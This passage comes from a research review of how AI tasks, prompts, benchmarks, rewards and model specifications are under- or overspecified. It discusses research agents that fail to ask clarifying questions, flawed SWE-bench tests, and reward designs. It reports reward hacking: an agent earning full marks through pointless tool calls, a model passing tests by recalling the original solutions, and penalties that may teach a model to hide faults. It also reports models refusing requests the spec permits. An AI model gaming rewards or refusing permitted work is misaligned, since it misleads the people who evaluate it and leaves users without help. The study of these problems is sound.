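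Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and graded the agents' reports against rubrics for the complete questions. On one benchmark, the average score of DR Tulu, a small model trained for research, fell from 0.79 to 0.62 when the questions omitted the scope and to 0.57 when everyday words replaced the technical terms. It fell to 0.29 when all three kinds of information were missing. Removing preferences generally lowered scores less.

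One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the reference to tonsil surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But across the questions tested, about half of the documents it cited supported its claims, whether or not the question was complete. A reader could not tell from checking the citations that the report had answered the wrong question.

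The agents rarely asked for the missing information. On the same benchmark, when all three kinds of information were removed, DR Tulu asked in 0.2% of runs and showed no sign of noticing a gap in 87%. GPT-5.4 asked in 18% and showed no sign of noticing in 74%. Nobody was there to reply, so an agent that asked instead of answering probably lost points.

Pu and colleagues discarded altered questions that were complete in their own right, but this study doesn't seem to have done so. A general question about tranexamic acid is complete, for example, and an agent that answers it hasn't misunderstood anything. The lower score measures how far the answer is from what the user had in mind. It also gives no credit for stating an assumption, even though that lets a reader see at once that the report is about the wrong kind of bleeding. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated their assumptions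 lost more points than reports that didn't, possibly because agents state assumptions when the gap is larger.

### Requirements that prompts leave out

A developer who builds a product on a language model has to write one prompt that works for every customer, which is harder than asking a single question. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for such prompts, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A typical prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the answers met all 20.

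In 41% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. It did so for 71% of requirements about format, but for only 23% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A prompt that worked when a developer tested it could therefore fail after a model update, even if the prompt stayed the same.

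Stating every requirement in a prompt can make a model neglect some of them. Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o followed them 85.0% of the time and Llama 3.3, a smaller model, 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but models also got worse at following some that had no obvious conflict with the rest. As discussed earlier, the number of entries in a goal or reward function is a poor measure of overspecification. The number of requirements is a better measure for prompts, because adding one that rules nothing out can still make the model neglect another.

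Developers don't seem to know which requirements they can leave out. Models met 65% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being told to. The researchers therefore wrote a program that tries different selections of requirements, checks each selection against all 20 requirements and keeps the best. Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, the program raised average compliance by 3.8 percentage points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Rewriting the whole prompt, with feedback on every requirement, raised compliance by 5.8 points but shortened it less.

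These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists. It still makes sense to keep a short list in the prompt and a full one for testing every new version of the model.

### Requests that rule out good plans

A request can also be overspecified. Suppose a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. They might accept a rating of 3.3 if meals cost less than $30, but they don't mention this because they haven't seen what is on offer. A planning program that takes the request literally never considers those cheaper restaurants.

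*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before planning. An agent can ask a simulated user about their preferences or show them possible plans, using up to ten units of feedback. It then rewrites the conditions that the planner must follow. In one example, the ideal revision lowers the minimum restaurant rating from 3.8 to 3.3 where the average meal costs less than $30, and keeps it at 3.8 for all other restaurants.

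To score a revision, the researchers compare A, the set of plans the user would accept, with S, the set of plans the conditions allow:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{w(S \cap A)}{w(A)}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{w(S \cap A)}{w(S)}$$

Here w is the total weight of a set of plans. A plan's weight is the distance between its value to the user and the lowest value they would accept, so borderline plans hardly count. Suppose the acceptable plans weigh 20 in total, and the conditions allow plans with a total weight of 5, of which acceptable plans make up 4. Then recall is 20% and precision is 80%. Low recall suggests overspecification, and low precision suggests underspecification. F₁ combines the two into one score by taking their harmonic mean, which is 32% here.

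The researchers added a suitable trade-off to each of 88 travel requests and 87 shopping requests. The travel results included these:

| Conditions given to the planner | Recall | Precision | Planner delivers an acceptable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.8% | 12.5% | 12% |
| No conditions | 100% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Original request plus the right trade-off | 53.8% | 26.5% | 55% |
| Revised after asking about preferences | 9.6% | 14.7% | 22% |
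| Revised after showing plans outside the request | 43.6% | 14.2% | 35% |

The last two rows both use Gemini 3.6 Flash with the same limit on feedback. Showing plans raised F₁ from 5.3% to 15.0%, because users can judge a trade-off they see more easily than they can describe one in advance. (Robots also use concrete options when they ask about preferences to fill gaps in a demonstration.) Yet when agents could choose how to interact, they showed plans in only a tenth of their actions and spent three quarters asking questions and checking plans on their own.

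Gemini 3.6 Flash did about as well when it chose its own way of interacting as when it showed plans, with acceptable plans in 31% to 36% of cases. Showing plans let in many more good plans but also many bad ones. Since the planner has to find only one good plan, an agent would do better, after the first few units of feedback, to concentrate on excluding what the user would reject.

The original requests had low recall by design, since each had to exclude a good trade-off. The study also counts a plan as "acceptable" only if the user values it almost as highly as the best plan the original request allows. Under this strict definition, seven eighths of what the request allows, by weight, is unacceptable, although a real traveller who got everything they asked for might be content. Some of the increase from 12% to 55% may come from telling the planner that the user cares about cheap meals, rather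 than from relaxing the rating.

In a check with 20 people, most made the same choice as the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, with a tie in the other. But these people were choosing for a traveller described to them, whose preferences were fixed. People planning their own holidays may change their minds as they look at the options.

### Tests that don't match the request

Code written by a model is often judged by automated tests, which can check for requirements that the task description doesn't state. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects. The model sees a description of a problem and the existing code, but not the tests. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws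 in 59.4% of these tasks.

In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests rejected correct code because of how it was written. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails immediately.

In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features the description left out. One task came from a code change that fixed three problems. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three, so a model that does only what the description asks will fail.

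The two faults need different repairs. A narrow test is overspecified, so someone has to rewrite it to check what the code does. A wide test checks for additional features that may be worth having, so the designer can either remove those checks or add the features to the description. In a later audit, OpenAI called this second fault "underspecified prompts" instead of "wide tests", attributing the same mismatch to the request.

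The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that o3 found difficult. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. But once the best models can solve nearly all the sound tasks, their scores differ largely because of the flawed ones. A model can pass some of these by remembering the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled from the project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't. The benchmark is then misspecified as a measure of programming skill, because a model scores better by remembering the answer than by solving the stated problem.

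OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and that human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The company withdrew its recommendation. (Pu and colleagues took their program repairs from this benchmark, but they kept only tasks that three models had solved, which should have removed most of the tests that reject correct code.)

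The second audit also found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. The first audit had little chance of finding such tests because it examined only tasks that a model often failed. Designers who investigate only surprising failures tend to find graders that are too strict and miss ones that are too lenient.

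### Paying for the steps as well as the result

Graders for agents often score how the work is done as well as its result. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, trained small language models to use simulated copies of two office programs, Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores shared documents. In the most complex job, the agent had to create a sub-task in Jira and a page in Confluence. The reward had these parts:

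| What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|
| Fills in a field correctly (five in Jira, four in Confluence) | 0.10 each |
| Looks up the parent item, creates the new one, then checks it | up to 0.15 per program |
| Completes both halves of the job | 0.15 |
| Omits a required item, or submits one in an invalid form | −0.25 each |
| Creates a duplicate, or calls a tool that doesn't exist | −0.15 each |
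| Makes more than six calls | −0.05 per extra call |

The positive parts add up to 1.35, but the final reward is capped at 1, so the order of the steps matters less than it seems to. An agent that creates both items correctly without looking anything up earns at least 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.05, which counts as 1. The cap also hides mistakes, because an agent that follows every step but gets three fields wrong earns 1.35 − 0.30 = 1.05. A page with the wrong title and the wrong text could therefore get a perfect score if the grader accepts it as valid.

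In the simpler job of creating only a sub-task, the correct fields are worth 0.50 in total, so an agent also needs the points for the steps. An agent that creates a perfect sub-task straight away scores less than one that looks up the parent task first. This scoring is overspecified if the designer cares only about the finished sub-task, especially since the simulated program already rejects a parent that doesn't exist. With a real company's records, looking first and checking afterwards can prevent serious mistakes, so the designer may have good reason to reward those steps.

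Another reward was much worse. It gave the agent 0.25 for each tool call when moving a ticket to a new status, and deducted nothing for pointless or invented calls. One run changed the status nine times and got full marks. The code also mistakenly compared a number with text, so the smaller model lost a bonus for using the documented format, while the larger model got it.

Training raised the average reward for creating a page from 0.35 to 1.00. But the researchers measured this with the same reward and prompts they used for training, and each job had only 6 to 12 prompts. The result shows that the model learned to satisfy the reward, but not how well it would do on new requests. The researchers also doubt that anyone could write such rewards by hand for hundreds of software functions. They suggest generating the checks on individual fields from the programs' technical documentation, which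 would leave only the points for the order of steps to human judgment.

### Repairing graders during training

No program can check whether a piece of creative writing or role-play is correct, so another language model usually grades it with a rubric. A rubric that works well at the start of training may stop working once the model being trained has learned to exploit it, or once every answer gets nearly the same score. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) repair the graders during training.

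Their system is a network of graders. Each has its own criteria and way of scoring, such as a continuous score, a checklist or a deduction for specific faults. A separate rule combines the results. Every five training steps, an AI agent reads recent answers and the scores each grader gave them, and looks for a fault. It proposes several repairs to the graders and tries them on the same answers. A repair must correct the scores of the faulty answers without disturbing those of the good ones. If none does, the old graders stay.

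Adding a criterion may not be enough to fix a rubric, so it matters that the designer can also change the scoring method. Suppose a grader averages five criteria. An answer full of invented statistics scores 0.9 on each, and an honest but duller answer scores 0.75 on each. The designer adds a sixth criterion, whether claims are supported, on which the first answer scores 0.2 and the second 0.9. The averages are now 0.783 and 0.775, so the answer with invented statistics still scores higher. If the designer instead keeps the original five criteria and deducts 0.5 from the average for invented statistics, the scores are 0.4 and 0.75.

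Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and had three stronger models judge the results:

| Training | Writing quality | Role-play quality | Writing with signs of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% |
| Four existing rubric methods | 56.2 to 56.5 | 58.6 to 60.0 | 10.1% to 14.7% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% |
| Final EvoRS graders, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | not listed here |

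The advantage in writing is small, about half a point over the best alternative. In role-play it is much larger, and all four existing methods left the model worse than before training. The last row shows that the graders EvoRS ended up with did not help role-play when the researchers used them from the beginning. This suggests that the repairs suited the faults the model had at each stage, and that a designer couldn't get the same benefit by writing a more thorough rubric in advance. Letting the system change only the criteria also lost most of the role-play gain, with a score of 61.2.

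Testing repaired graders on old answers can't show how the model will respond once it trains with them. A new penalty may teach it to hide a fault, as Google's misapplied penalty did. EvoRS can check again five steps later, but it will find the new problem only if the AI agent recognises it as one. Nobody in this loop asks people whether the graders still reflect what they want.

### Conflicts between written principles

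AI companies also write down general principles for their models' behaviour, and these documents are long enough to contain contradictions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec by finding requests that models answer differently. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two worthwhile values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve a company's IT costs.

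Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores for the value on which the models differed more. They then had three models from different companies judge whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, which all five are supposed to follow.

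If five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer can satisfy them. By majority vote of the judges, all five answers failed on 9.7% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, and on 0.7% of those where they disagreed little. In one type of case, the Model Spec required models both to assume that users mean well and to avoid helping with harm, so a refusal broke the first principle and a helpful answer broke the second.

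Other requests exposed underspecification. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested legal ways to stay safe. The judge rated all the answers as equally compliant, though most people would prefer the more helpful ones.

The judges also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer provided it. OpenAI's o3 found no false statements in the answer and approved it, but Claude Sonnet 4 considered the omission itself a breach of factual accuracy. Such disputes can show authors where the wording needs revision. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026)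 recommends checking other written rules the same way, using judges from different companies, since related models may agree only because they share biases.

However, a model's behaviour is indirect evidence about the text of its specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues see this as a tension within the Model Spec, which tells models to present any point of view on request. It is equally possible that the principle is clear and the models fail to follow it. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method misses any contradiction that all models resolve in the same way.

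Xie and colleagues therefore check the text itself. They divide the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition P for when it applies and a requirement Q for what the model must then do. Rules i and j are inconsistent if there is some situation s where

$$P_i(s) \ \text{and}\ P_j(s)\ \text{both hold, but no response satisfies both}\ Q_i(s)\ \text{and}\ Q_j(s)$$

The Model Spec ranks its sections by authority, and when two rules disagree, the higher-ranking one wins, so only rules of equal rank can conflict in this sense. That still leaves too many pairs to check one at a time, and most pairs are unrelated. The researchers group related rules and give each group to a language model, along with the rules' examples and exceptions. To report a conflict, the model must describe a specific situation where it arises and explain why the surrounding text doesn't resolve it.

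In one conflict it found, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error, and wants only the code back. Under one rule, the model should change nothing the user didn't ask it to change, but under another, code meant for use should typically run. The model can't follow both. The word "typically" arguably allows an exception, but the text doesn't specify whether this is one. A single added sentence could settle it.

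The method reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five of them, at a cost of about $11 each. They sent these to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively and began discussing them. With only 13 reports to read, a person can easily tolerate eight false alarms. Nobody knows how many conflicts the method missed, so if it reported no conflicts in a document, that wouldn't show the document is consistent.
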